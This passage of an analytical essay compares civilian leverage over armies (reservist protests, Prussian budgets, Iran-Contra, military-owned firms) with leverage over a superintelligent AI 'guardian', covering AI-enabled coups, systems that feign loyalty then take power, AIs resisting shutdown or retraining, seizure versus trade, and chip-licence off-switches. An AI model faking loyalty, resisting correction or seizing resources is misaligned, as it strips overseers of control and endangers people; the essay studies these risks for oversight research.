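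When Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, reservists who had been refusing to serve went back to fight. They could not bear to withhold their service from a country under attack, so their threat did not meet the last of the four conditions for leverage. The Supreme Court struck down the July law in January 2024, but in March 2025 parliament passed a revised version of the change to how judges are chosen.

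The protest is also an awkward example for supporters of civilian control, because the reservists used the army's need for them against an elected government while their commanders urged them to report. The reservists replied that the government had broken its side of a bargain, and one of them, quoted by the Israeli research institute INSS (2023), described the overhaul as "violating the contract with the state". Reservists with the opposite politics could make the same threat against a government that wanted to strengthen the courts.

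### Compelling people to serve

A state that runs short of volunteers can pass a law to conscript the people it needs, so the third condition for leverage may not hold.

Governments have often succeeded in compelling people to fight. In *A Weapon Against War*, Levi and DeTray (1992) argue that people with moral doubts about a war refuse to fight only if they can bear the consequences of refusing, and governments can make those consequences worse. In the First World War, only 64,700 of some 24 million registered Americans, or 0.27 percent, asked for exemption as conscientious objectors. The army inducted 20,873 of those whose claims it accepted, and about 80 percent of them soon gave up their objection in training camps, where some suffered physical abuse. Courts-martial imprisoned 450 men who refused every kind of service and sentenced 17 to death, but the government executed none of them.

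Few people object openly when the punishment is this harsh, but many more evade service quietly. In the American Civil War, the Union drew about 777,000 names in its drafts, and some 161,000 men, around a fifth, never reported. Officials exempted or sent home most of the others and held about 207,000 liable to serve. Of these, 87,000 paid a fee to stay at home, 74,000 hired substitutes, and only 46,000, about 6 percent of the names drawn, joined the army themselves.

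The Union still won the war, mostly with volunteers, many of them attracted by cash bounties. Draft evasion made soldiers more expensive but did not prevent the Union from recruiting them. A draft also needs willing people to run it, such as clerks to keep the registers, doctors to examine recruits and police to find those who hide. If these people cooperate, the state can probably fill its infantry, but skilled work is harder to compel. Lappin writes that the Israeli air force can discipline a reserve pilot who stays at home but cannot force him to do his job.

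### How far drones have replaced soldiers

Early military drones needed many people. Rob Perrin, an American reservist who was about to train as a Predator pilot, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a remotely piloted aircraft "demands more manning than a manned aircraft per sortie". A drone could stay in the air longer than one crew could work, so fresh crews had to take over.

The war in Ukraine has since shown that machines can do much more of the fighting. Ukrainian officials credit drones with most Russian losses, and in July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had taken prisoners in an assault using only drones and ground robots. Yet Ukraine has remained badly short of soldiers. In January 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, the incoming defence minister, told parliament that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and that the authorities were looking for some 2 million people who had avoided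 mobilisation. If drones could already replace infantry on a large scale, these absences would matter much less.

Richer countries that are not at war also expect to need more soldiers. Germany's military service law, in force since January 2026, is meant to help raise the number of active troops from roughly 180,000 to about 260,000 by 2035. It relies on volunteers at first, but parliament can vote for compulsory service if too few sign up.

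Armies still need infantry to hold ground, although drones let them hold the same area with fewer people. Even self-guided drones need people to arm and launch them and to repair those that return. So far, machines have shifted some of the need for people from riflemen to operators and technicians. A government might find this smaller group easier to buy off or select for loyalty, which is part of the worry about AI-enabled coups. But it would struggle to replace these skilled people quickly, as the Israeli air force would have found if its drone operators had stayed at home.

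## The view that an armed force can find its own income

Sceptics of material control think that soldiers with weapons and discipline will find money somewhere. Niccolò Machiavelli, who had organised a militia for the Florentine republic, gave the classic version of this view in the early sixteenth century. He argues in *Money Is Not the Sinews of War*, a chapter of his *Discourses on Livy* (Standard Ebooks edition), that a ruler can't get good soldiers with gold alone, but that once he has them, they can readily get gold for him.

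Most of Machiavelli's evidence concerns rich rulers who lost. A king of Macedonia showed his treasure to envoys from the Gauls to intimidate them. They had come to make peace, but they broke off the talks and ruined him to get the gold. The Romans never went short of money, because people who feared them brought it to their camp. Machiavelli concedes that money is necessary "in a secondary place", though he thinks good soldiers can always supply it.

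Machiavelli also answers a well-known counterexample, a Spartan king who supposedly had to risk a losing battle because he could no longer pay his men. He replies that hunger has the same effect, since an army that must fight or starve will always fight. If he is right, a legislature that cuts off an army's supplies to restrain it may drive it to fight instead.

Machiavelli was thinking of foreign wars, and the soldiers he describes get their gold mainly by taking it from other countries. Governments and armies have since found less violent ways to get money when a legislature refuses it. They have kept spending revenue from existing taxes without a new budget, asked foreigners for help, and gone into business.

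### Prussia without a budget

King Wilhelm I of Prussia wanted a larger army whose conscripts served for three years. The liberals who controlled parliament's lower house wanted shorter service and refused to pay for his plan. In September 1862 Wilhelm turned to Otto von Bismarck, who was willing to govern against the lower house. The king soon lost his nerve. In Reading Hall's *Bismarck and the Foundation of the German Empire*, Wilhelm tells Bismarck on a train that he can picture both of them being beheaded outside his castle.

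The Prussian deputies had less control over money than it seemed. The constitution required a new budget law every year, but it also kept existing taxes in force until a new law changed them. The deputies could refuse to approve the government's spending, but the taxes kept coming in. The English Parliament had avoided this weakness after 1688 by granting some of the Crown's most important taxes for short periods.

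Bismarck argued that the government could spend the money without a budget. A budget needed the agreement of both houses and the king, but the upper house had unanimously rejected the one the deputies passed, which left out the disputed army money. The constitution did not provide for this case. Bismarck concluded that the government had to carry on, since nobody could expect it to close its offices and stop paying the troops.

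In *Excerpts from Bismarck's "Blood and Iron" Speech*, Bismarck tells the deputies' budget committee that without a budget the constitution "offers no way out", and asks what a government should do if an assembly decided that all standing armies were unnecessary. The question was fair, because an assembly can refuse money unreasonably. But a gap in the constitution doesn't show that the government may spend without authorisation. One could equally conclude that it must stop spending and compromise. The Spectator reported in January 1863 that Bismarck had told the full House that the real issue was where power lay.

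The deputies protested to the king by 255 votes to 68, refused the army money for 1863, and put off deciding how much of the illegal spending the ministers should repay personally. Meanwhile, officials kept collecting taxes and paying soldiers. The Antideficiency Act gives American clerks a reason to refuse such payments, but Prussian officials answered to the king and had strong reason to obey him.

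Existing taxes covered most of the Prussian army's costs, but wars required extra cash. The deputies refused a loan for the war against Denmark in 1864, and the government fought it anyway. In 1865 it raised about 13 million thalers by giving up its rights in the Cologne-Minden railway, a deal described in Fritz Stern's *Gold and Iron* (1977). That was about a twelfth of the 154 million thalers that parliament later authorised for all state spending in 1866.

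Prussia defeated Austria in July 1866, and the liberals lost many seats in an election held on the day of the decisive battle. Bismarck then asked parliament for an *indemnity*, a law treating the spending of 1862 to 1865 as if a lawful budget had covered it. In *Bismarck's Parliamentary Speech on the Prussian Indemnity Bill*, he declines to admit fault and points out that the situation has shifted in the government's favour. The deputies passed it by 230 votes to 75.

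The deputies approved the spending after the army had already used the money to win the war. Many of them also wanted Prussia to unite Germany, so they were reluctant to punish Bismarck, the minister who was doing it. Even so, supporters of the indemnity could say that he had accepted parliament's right to approve spending, and the law did require the government to account for its finances the following year.

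Later parliaments had even less opportunity to refuse. According to the introduction to Bismarck's speech on the constitution of the North German Confederation, the liberals had to accept an "Iron Law" that tied the army's size to the population and fixed its budget until 1871. In 1874 the parliament of the new German Empire, the Reichstag, agreed to fix the army's peacetime strength for seven years at a time. Reichstag terms lasted only three years, so a parliament could serve its full term without voting on the size of the army. When the Reichstag offered only three years in 1887, Bismarck dissolved it, and the next Reichstag agreed to seven.

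### Japan's carry-over rule

The drafters of Japan's 1889 constitution knew about the Prussian conflict and closed the gap in advance. Under Article 71 of *The Constitution of the Empire of Japan* ("The World and Japan" Database), the government would carry out the previous year's budget whenever the Diet, Japan's parliament, failed to pass a new one. Article 63 kept old taxes in force. Article 67 stopped the Diet from cutting established spending that rested on the emperor's powers, unless the government agreed. Those powers included setting the peacetime size of the army and navy. The Spectator observed in 1889 that the carry-over rule seriously limited the Diet's power. The automatic funding bill before the US Congress in 2026 would create a similar default.

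Still, the rule only guaranteed last year's amount. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, a budget frozen for five years loses about 14 percent of its buying power. A freeze constrains a navy sooner if it wants new battleships. The Diet therefore kept some control over military growth, but little over existing forces.

The lower house used that control in 1893, when it resisted paying for warships. *伊藤博文における議会と予算* (2017), a study of Ito Hirobumi's ideas about parliament and budgets, cites the historian Toriumi Yasushi's account of how the dispute was settled. Ito, then prime minister, had the emperor mediate instead of following Bismarck's example, and the court, the government and the house each gave something up. The court and the officials contributed part of their income towards the ships.

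### Foreign money for the contras

A government can also use gifts from abroad to replace money that its legislature refuses. In the early 1980s the CIA was using money from Congress to arm and feed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. Congress limited this aid to $24 million for the 1984 fiscal year, then cut off all money for the contras' military operations through the Boland Amendment, which President Ronald Reagan signed in October 1984.

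Reagan nevertheless wanted his staff to keep the contras going. The Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1987) found that he and his national security staff secretly raised $34 million from other countries between June 1984 and the beginning of 1986. That is roughly $21 million a year, close to the last amount Congress had allowed. Saudi Arabia gave $32 million, according to *The Enterprise and Its Finances*, a chapter of independent counsel Lawrence Walsh's final report on the affair.

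Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North, who ran the operation from the White House, then helped to build a private supply organisation called the Enterprise. It had its own aircraft, pilots, airfield, ship and Swiss bank accounts. In 1986 it received $30.3 million from selling American missiles to Iran and replacements to Israel, but passed only $12.2 million to the US government. North used part of the difference to support the contras. He later testified that the CIA's director, William Casey, had wanted a permanent organisation of this kind that could operate anywhere without Congress reviewing it. Casey had died by then, so the claim rests almost entirely on North's word.

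The scheme shows some of the drawbacks of relying on secret money. North's partners, the retired general Richard Secord and the businessman Albert Hakim, set up a shell company to hide their markup on weapons from the contras. They and an associate took about $4.6 million in profits from the contra arms sales. Secord acknowledged to Congress that foreign donors could also expect favours in return. After the story broke in November 1986, Switzerland froze the Enterprise's accounts, which still held $7.8 million.

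By then, however, the money had helped the contras hold out until Congress began moving, in the summer of 1986, to lift its ban and give them $100 million. A force that finds outside money may need only enough to survive until the legislature changes its mind.

The committees called the operation "a flagrant violation of the appropriations clause", but North's convictions were overturned on appeal and President George H. W. Bush pardoned several other officials. The affair is good evidence that a president can supply a small force against the will of Congress, but much weaker evidence that a president could supply a large one. The Pentagon was spending about $250 billion a year at the time, so $34 million would have kept it running for a little over an hour.

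Some large armies openly receive substantial foreign money. Egypt's has long been allotted about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid. The US Congress, rather than the Egyptian parliament, approves this money and has sometimes attached human rights conditions to it. Foreign aid can therefore free an army from its own legislature while giving another country's legislature leverage over it.

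### Armies that own companies

Business income is harder to cut off, because the army keeps earning it year after year. Myanmar's military runs two large conglomerates, Myanmar Economic Holdings Limited and Myanmar Economic Corporation. UN News' *Myanmar companies bankroll 'brutal operations' of military* says that senior military leaders, including the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, own and influence both. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar, which had already documented murder, sexual violence and other crimes by the armed forces, counted 120 businesses that the conglomerates owned and 27 more with ties to them in *The Economic Interests of the Myanmar Military* (2019). According to Global Witness's (2019) summary of the findings, these businesses gave the military huge off-budget income and let it operate without civilian oversight. The military also solicited donations in September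 2017, during its campaign against the Rohingya minority, which are listed in an annex to the mission's report, according to the UN library's record.

Nobody has a reliable total for the business income of Myanmar's military, and one widely repeated figure is badly misleading. Amnesty International's *Military Ltd* (2020) used company records to show that the military conglomerate MEHL paid about 107 billion kyat in dividends between 1990 and 2011, most of it to military units. Amnesty converted this to about $18 billion at the official rate of roughly 6 kyat to the dollar. At the 2011 open-market rate of around 800 kyat to the dollar, the total would be about $134 million. The earlier payments were worth more than that when MEHL made them, because the kyat was stronger then, but the true figure must be far below $18 billion. The dividend total also excludes the military's other conglomerate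 and whatever MEHL kept for itself.

Human Rights Watch's *How Myanmar's Armed Forces Fund Atrocities* (2019) argued that Myanmar would have to reduce the military's economic power if it wanted civilian control. In February 2021 the army overthrew the elected government. The income from its companies probably made the coup less risky, but the army had other reasons to think it could ignore civilians. The constitution had already given it a quarter of the seats in parliament and control of three security ministries.

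Since the coup, the generals have controlled the state budget as well, so the remaining constraints on them are mostly foreign. Tom Andrews, the UN's special rapporteur on Myanmar, reported in 2024 that the military's purchases of weapons and related supplies through the international banking system had fallen by a third in a year, from $377 million to $253 million. The generals had money, but some foreign banks and suppliers had become less willing to deal with them.

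Egypt's armed forces have a wider range of businesses, which Yezid Sayigh of the Carnegie Middle East Center describes in *Owners of the Republic* (2019). Military agencies produce goods including food, cement and steel, and manage a large amount of public construction. President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, a former general, put their share of the economy at 1.5 to 2 percent in 2016, while others have suggested 40 percent or more. Sayigh considers the largest estimates exaggerated, but he can't give an exact figure because the agencies publish so little and the constitution lets the armed forces' budget appear as a single number.

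His account also suggests that some of the military's off-budget income is public money. When an Egyptian military agency builds a road, a civilian ministry may pay for it out of its own budget. A parliament that wanted to reduce the army's income would therefore have to cut spending on roads and housing as well as defence. In 2022 Egypt promised the International Monetary Fund, in return for a loan, to reduce the state's role in the economy, including the military's, and to disclose more about its companies. The fund has since complained of slow progress.

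### Taking the businesses back

Armies don't always keep their companies. China's army expanded its businesses in the 1980s, when the government held down military spending and encouraged units to earn money. By the 1990s the army owned thousands of firms, including hotels, drug companies and nightclubs, and some units were smuggling goods. In July 1998 Jiang Zemin, the country's leader, ordered the army to give up its commercial businesses. Most closed or passed to civilian authorities within about a year.

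Indonesia's parliament tried something similar with a 2004 law that gave the government five years to take over all military businesses. Human Rights Watch reported in *Unkept Promise* (2010) that when the deadline came in October 2009, the government chose to supervise and restructure the army's foundations and cooperatives, which held most of the businesses, instead of taking them over.

China's effort was more complete mainly because Jiang controlled the officers who had to carry it out. He chaired the commission that commands the army, and the Communist Party decided who got promoted. Senior commanders also had reason to agree, because smuggling and moneymaking were damaging the army's discipline. The government compensated the army with a larger official budget, as James Mulvenon explains in *Soldiers of Fortune* (2001), a study of the army's businesses. In Indonesia, ministers relied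 on the army to list its own businesses, and the long deadline gave units time to sell or reorganise them. Officials there had also argued for years that the state budget covered only a fraction of the army's needs, which made it awkward to take away its other income.

The Chinese case still isn't a victory for a legislature, because the party gave the order and the army already obeyed the party. Some army business also survived that order, as units kept renting out property and selling services such as hospital care until Xi Jinping ordered an end to nearly all of this in 2016. Even so, Beijing compensated the army by replacing money it had earned for itself with money that the government could withhold, so Beijing was paying to make the army more dependent.

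China's army remained loyal to the party throughout its years in business, so an army with its own income will not necessarily disobey. Off-budget income weakens one reason for an army to obey, but other reasons may be enough.

### Which conditions each route defeats

The third of the four conditions for leverage, that the force cannot seize the input, did not hold in Prussia. Government officials took money that the deputies had refused, and they didn't need soldiers to do it. Military success then weakened the fourth condition, because the deputies no longer wanted to withhold money from an army that was uniting Germany. In Japan, seizure was unnecessary because the carry-over rule replaced lost funding up to the previous year's amount. The second condition, that the force cannot replace what it loses, therefore failed only up to that amount.

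Foreign money also defeats the second condition while the donors keep giving. Military companies defeat it more thoroughly, because they are already earning income when the legislature cuts the budget. They can also weaken the fourth condition, because civilians who close an army's cement works or stop its road building may hurt workers and customers before they hurt the army.

The first condition, that the force needs the input, held in every case. The Prussian army needed taxpayers, the contras needed Saudi donors, and Egypt's military companies need customers and workers. Money also can't buy everything a force needs. Machiavelli warned that gold alone doesn't provide good soldiers, and in February 2024 Myanmar's generals, who controlled both their companies and the state budget, brought a long-dormant conscription law into force because they were short of troops.

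## The view that a self-supplying guardian would need nothing from its overseers

Every armed force so far has needed people for something, even those that, like Myanmar's, no longer needed a legislature's money. Those most pessimistic about AI think this need could disappear. If a guardian ran its own mines, power plants and factories, and built its own soldiers, its overseers would have nothing to withhold from it.

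A human ruler could gain much the same independence by replacing his subordinates with machines, and most writing on the subject starts with that case.

### Rulers who could replace everyone

Even a dictator needs soldiers to carry out his orders, civil servants to run his government, and workers to produce what he taxes. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that relying on these people spreads power through society, and that AI could end that dependence by replacing them all with systems loyal to one person. Strikes would fail because AI workers would do the strikers' jobs. The ruler could even discard the allies who had helped him seize power.

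The argument concerns machines well beyond today's, which would outdo top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and could do physical work through robots. But a coup wouldn't need a fully automated army. In the past, a few battalions have been enough when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

In one Forethought scenario, a company automates its own workforce and builds a huge number of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make tiny drones that attack key officials. Inspectors who watched only weapons factories would have missed the danger, so Forethought recommends overseeing machinery according to what it could produce. Outsiders lose their leverage once the company has built all this, because it no longer needs investors or customers. Before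 then, they have little reason to refuse it anything.

Some states already need little from most of their citizens. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI with oil in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays. They think governments and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because people can threaten their hold on power. A *rentier state*, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil, hardly needs its citizens' taxes. It needs enough workers to get the oil to port, but it can neglect everyone else's schooling without losing revenue.

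Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. An oil state still needs people to staff its wells, army and ministries, and it has a reason to develop other industries because the oil will run out. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might not need those people or have a reason to diversify. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5 percent of revenue in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, whereas oil provides about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's.

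The oil states are mixed evidence. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine draw on the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who explain Oman's generosity by a credible threat of revolt. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in its oil fund.

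A state that doesn't need its people's taxes may still look after them if they can vote it out or threaten to revolt. Drago and Laine accept this, but they expect AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones to make revolt hopeless. Citizens would then have to rely on democratic institutions that were already strong when the AI arrived.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people can lose their leverage without anyone seizing power. Companies and states adopt AI because their rivals do. Each step may look sensible, but it also reduces the state's need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers. People might grow richer and keep voting while their government had less and less to lose by ignoring them.

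Kulveit and colleagues add that an obvious remedy, taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, could make this worse. Citizens would depend on the state for their living, while the state would depend on them for almost nothing. Emerson defines one side's power over another as equal to the other's dependence on it, so by his definition the state would gain power over its citizens by supporting them.

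Much of this argument rests on the history of states extending rights to people whose work and military service they needed. The evidence that conscription helped men win the vote supports part of it, but doesn't show that states take rights back once the need has gone. The United States ended its draft in 1973 and its citizens kept the vote, but the government still needed their taxes, and no state has yet stopped needing its people entirely.

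### When the AI is the enforcer

A ruler who replaced everybody with AI would depend on it completely. Forethought notes that if the systems had only pretended to be loyal, his coup might succeed for a while before they took power themselves. He would have no soldiers or officials left to send against them.

The overseers of a guardian stronger than any army would start in much the same position as civilians overseeing an army. But pessimists argue that the guardian could provide for itself everything an ordinary army gets from outsiders.

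Soldiers want pay because it feeds and houses them and their families. A guardian has none of these needs, so stopping its wages would achieve nothing unless it needed money for something else, such as electricity or chips. A legislature could refuse that money, but the guardian would need it only as long as it had to buy those things from others.

An ordinary army has to find new recruits every year, and any of them may refuse. A guardian could copy its software onto as many machines as it had, and the copies would have no fixed term of service. Robots wear out, though, so it would need a steady supply of new ones. Forethought cites Benjamin Todd's rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour over its working life, and that mass production could bring this below $1.

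Copies of a single system would also tend to obey or refuse an order together. Israel's reservists decided one by one, so the air force could lose some pilots and keep others. Collective refusal could help the overseers if the designers had trained the system to refuse unlawful orders. If that training had failed, there would probably be no minority of honest copies to refuse them.

Expertise gave those pilots their leverage. A superintelligence would have more expertise than the people it replaced. It might still not know how a particular chip factory runs, because engineers keep much of that knowledge in their heads. But it could probably learn by watching them or by experimenting, so the engineers' advantage might not last long.

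The argument is weakest on supplies, at least for now. People make and maintain the chips, power stations and cables that today's AI runs on. The guardian's other substitutes depend on these supplies too, because copies need chips and robots need factories. An industry has *closure* when it makes every input it needs, so that no outside supplier can stop it. A guardian whose industry had closure would need nothing material from its overseers. Without closure, it would have to stop some of its work once its stock of a missing part ran out, however clever it was. Forecasters disagree widely about how soon AI-run industry could reach closure.

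### How much a refusal to trade would cost

A good economic objection to this view is that even a guardian that could make everything itself would gain by trading with people who were worse than it at everything. This follows from David Ricardo's theory of *comparative advantage*, because trade lets the guardian concentrate on the work where its advantage is greatest while people do the work where their disadvantage is smallest.

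Suppose a guardian can make 1,000 chips or 1,000 meals in an hour, and a person can make one chip or ten meals. The guardian gives up one chip for each meal it makes, while the person gives up only a tenth of a chip. If the guardian wants ten meals for people in its care, it can make them and give up ten chips, or buy them from the person for five chips. Buying saves the guardian five chips, and the person gets five chips for an hour in which she could have made only one.

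If she refuses to sell, the guardian makes the meals itself and produces ten fewer chips. She would have wanted at least one chip for the meals, because she could have made one in that hour, so the guardian loses at most nine chips out of 1,000 by her refusal, or 0.9 percent of its output. Under comparative advantage, both sides can gain from trade, but the stronger side's gain may be tiny.

A hundred people who refused together could do much more damage. The table counts a meal as worth one chip. If the guardian wanted all 1,000 meals the group could make in an hour, their refusal could deprive it of up to 900 chips, nearly everything it could produce. They would lose this leverage if the guardian's industry grew and their own output did not.

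| Guardian's hourly capacity (chips or meals) | The 100 people's share of total output | The most they can cost the guardian |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 0.9% |

Humanity's leverage from ordinary trade therefore depends on its share of total output. Once that share is small, each doubling of the guardian's industry roughly halves the harm a strike can do. The strikers also have to stay united, and the guardian can offer any of them more money to return to work.

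People could have far more leverage than their share of output suggests if they made something the guardian could not make at all. If only people could make a certain lens for its chip factories, they could eventually stop the factories by withholding the lenses, even if lenses were a thousandth of total output. But that guardian would not be self-supplying, unlike the one in the example, which can always cook for itself.

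The example also assumes that the guardian wants meals, which is generous. *AGI will not make labor worthless*, an optimistic essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people are far from perfect substitutes for AI, so they can specialise and trade with it. Its author accepts that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people enough to eat.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a more general model to work out when an AI that cared nothing for people would accept terms that left them better off than before AI existed. People and the AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and people get a share $x$. With people's help, the AI works at full productivity on the remaining $1 - x$. Without their help, it has all the resources but works at only a fraction $\theta$ of its full productivity. So $\theta$ measures the AI's independence, from 0 if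 it can do nothing without people to 1 if it doesn't need them.

The AI gains from the partnership only if $1 - x$ is greater than $\theta$. People gain only if $x$ is greater than $x_h$, the share that would restore their old standard of living. Terms that suit both sides therefore require

$$\theta < 1 - x_h$$

If people need a share larger than $x_h$ just to keep doing the work the AI relies on, that share replaces $x_h$ in the condition. Otherwise, if AI made resources five times as productive in human hands, $x_h$ would be one fifth, and the AI would agree to such terms only if it would lose more than a fifth of its productivity without people. The AI's overall capability does not appear in the condition, so how much it has to offer people depends on how much it relies on them, however capable it is.

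Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable. The AI might keep needing people if new tasks kept appearing that only people could do. His standard is also higher than the one that matters to overseers, who might still have a little influence over a guardian even after people had become poorer than they were before AI.

### Why trade must also beat seizure

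Ricardo's theory assumes that either side can decline to trade and carry on alone. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, an online essay, describes a case in which England's dictator conquers Portugal. He would still gain by giving the Portuguese the work that suited them best, but he would decide whether they gained anything. Horses were in a similar position when cars arrived, because they had never been free to refuse their owners.

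Yudkowsky explains comparative advantage in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), but points out that a weaker party's land may be worth more than its labour. The European powers could have profited from peaceful trade with Native Americans, but they could also take the land. He also would not be reassured by how little people need. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and he compares asking a superintelligence to spare that light with asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77. Being able to afford it easily does not by itself give Arnault a reason to pay.

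In the example with meals, one person's trade is worth at most nine chips an hour to the guardian. Imagine that her land and electricity could produce 30 chips an hour if the guardian had them. It would then do better to take them, unless seizing and holding them cost it at least 21 chips an hour. If $T$ is the guardian's gain from trade, $R$ is what it could make with her resources, and $C$ is the cost of taking them, trade wins only when

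$$T > R - C$$

A more capable guardian would probably get more out of the same resources and find them easier to take, so $R$ would rise and $C$ would fall, while its gain from trading with her would stay close to nine chips. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, but he makes an exception for this case. As Mohseni reports it, starving people could benefit the AI if the energy they use could go into making more AI.

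People could make seizure less worthwhile by threatening to fight. But in Mohseni's model, people facing a fully independent AI can keep their old standard of living only if they could destroy more than a fraction $x_h$ of its potential output, which is more than a fifth with the earlier figures. Weapons that destructive are among the first things a guardian against catastrophes would probably take away.

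A guardian with a narrow mandate might never consider taking anyone's land. Its goals would then protect people, as Goertzel and Yudkowsky originally intended, and trade would add little protection. Matthew Barnett, whom Mohseni cites as a dissenter, argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. That seems plausible for a guardian whose overseers had been threatening to cut it off, since it could ignore the threat. But people who were safe for this reason would still have no control over what the guardian did.

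### Property and contract rights for AI

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, to make trade valuable enough to prevent a war between people and AI. Companies already have these rights, although they are not human and often have goals that people don't share.

They begin with AIs that are as capable as people but have somewhat different goals. Under present law, such an AI would be its maker's property. The maker would want to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI would want to prevent that. Each side would therefore have a reason to strike first, even though both would be better off at peace.

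Suppose, using invented numbers, that peace is worth 3 to each side, and that attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 5 to the attacker and 0 to the victim. If both attack, each gets 1. Attacking is then better whatever the other side does, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. If peace also brings each side trade worth 10 over the coming years, staying at peace with a peaceful opponent is worth 13, compared with 5 for attacking it. But attacking is still the best response to an attack, so each side still needs some confidence that the other will stay peaceful.

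Salib and Goldstein explain why simpler promises would not work. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because after a breach there would be nobody left to sue. People could promise not to switch AIs off, but they could not credibly commit to keeping that promise as AIs grew more powerful. Ordinary deals, such as supplying computing power in return for a cure for a cancer, are small enough for courts to enforce. Billions of them would give both sides a growing interest in peace.

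This argument is reasonable for an AI that people could still defeat or badly hurt, but much weaker for a guardian that already holds superior force. Such a guardian would lose little by attacking, and a human attack would do it little harm. In the invented numbers, trade would keep it from attacking only if trade were worth more than the 2 points it would gain by doing so. That becomes less likely as humanity's share of output falls. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar result in another simple game, where peace is stable only if the AI expects confrontation to leave it worse off.

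The courts would also be powerless. When a company breaks a contract, a court can have officers seize its property, but no officers could seize anything from a guardian stronger than every army. Its small contracts would be as hard to enforce as a promise not to destroy humanity. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026), which favours cooperation with AI, concedes that people could no longer enforce that cooperation once AI had surpassed them. Salib and Goldstein themselves set aside the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans" (quoted in Mohseni).

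Giving AIs rights might even speed up the overseers' loss of leverage. An AI that could own property could legally sell cures, buy power stations and stockpile chips. Like an army that owns companies, it would have income from outside its budget, so a later refusal to supply it would have less effect. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AIs inalienable ownership of the computing power they need to exist, which legislators could then never lawfully cut off. Anyone who wanted to keep a guardian dependent would do nearly the opposite, supplying it for short periods and forbidding it to save.

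*Against Coercion* also argues that AIs would keep to the agreement because it protected them from each other. That reason might hold among several AIs of similar strength, but a single guardian ordered to prevent rivals from emerging, like Goertzel's Nanny, would have no equals to be protected from.

### Consent and knowledge

A guardian with its own factories and a limited mandate would need much less cooperation from people than a government does. Governments collect taxes and keep order largely because most people comply without being forced, as Kulveit and colleagues note, and coercing everyone all the time would be very expensive. The guardian would have to stop a small number of people from doing a small number of dangerous things, but it would not have to collect taxes or run schools. Cheap surveillance and drones would make it easier to stop those people without the public's consent.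 The guardian might still care about consent if its designers had given it that goal, as Goertzel wanted for his Nanny. If it didn't care, people would gain no leverage by threatening to withdraw their consent.

The other suggestion is that a guardian would need people to tell it what they value. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are. In a passage that Mohseni quotes, Russell argues that such a machine "will defer to human control actions". If someone reaches for the off switch, the machine learns that it may be making a mistake, which gives it a reason to let them press it.

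This could be a valuable safeguard, but it works only if the designers succeed in giving the machine that aim. A guardian that wanted something else would have no reason to learn from the person at the switch. Even a well-designed one might defer less as it became more certain, perhaps wrongly, that it knew what people wanted. People would also struggle to use their knowledge of what they want as leverage, because a guardian that watched them for signs of catastrophe could learn a lot about what they valued without asking.

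## The view that dependence can be built into a guardian

A guardian's first chips and electricity would come from people, because it would not start out with its own mines and factories. Some researchers have proposed ways to keep an AI dependent on what people provide. Those who hold this view accept that the pessimists may be right about a self-supplying guardian, but argue that nobody has to build one.

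Four kinds of proposal could create this dependence. Most were written for other purposes, such as catching smuggled chips, so applying them to a guardian stretches them somewhat.

| What people withhold | Who withholds it | What happens if they do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for a chip to run | Whoever holds the signing keys | The chip stops |
| New chips | Chip companies and the governments that regulate them | No new chips arrive, but old ones keep running |
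| Machines and time for a task | Whoever approves the task | Work stops when the grant ends |
| A reward the AI wants | Whoever guards the rewards | The AI goes unrewarded but keeps its strength |

An army's appropriation also lapses if legislators do nothing. Chip licences and task grants are the closest equivalents, because the guardian loses the use of something it already has if nobody renews them.

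### Chips that stop without a licence

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed putting a security module on every high-performance AI chip for data centres. The module would stop the chip from working without a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator, much as some commercial software stops working when a subscription ends. The think tank mainly wanted to enforce American export controls. A chip that reached a forbidden buyer would be useless once its licence ran out.

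Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design for such a licence. It works as follows:

1. A small circuit on the chip, called a security block, generates a long random number. The chip's owner passes this number to the authoriser.
2. If the authoriser approves, it signs the number with a secret key. The signed number is the licence.
3. The block checks the signature with a matching public key, which the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. A public key can confirm a signature but can't produce one, so someone who takes the chip apart finds nothing that would help to forge a licence.
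4. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
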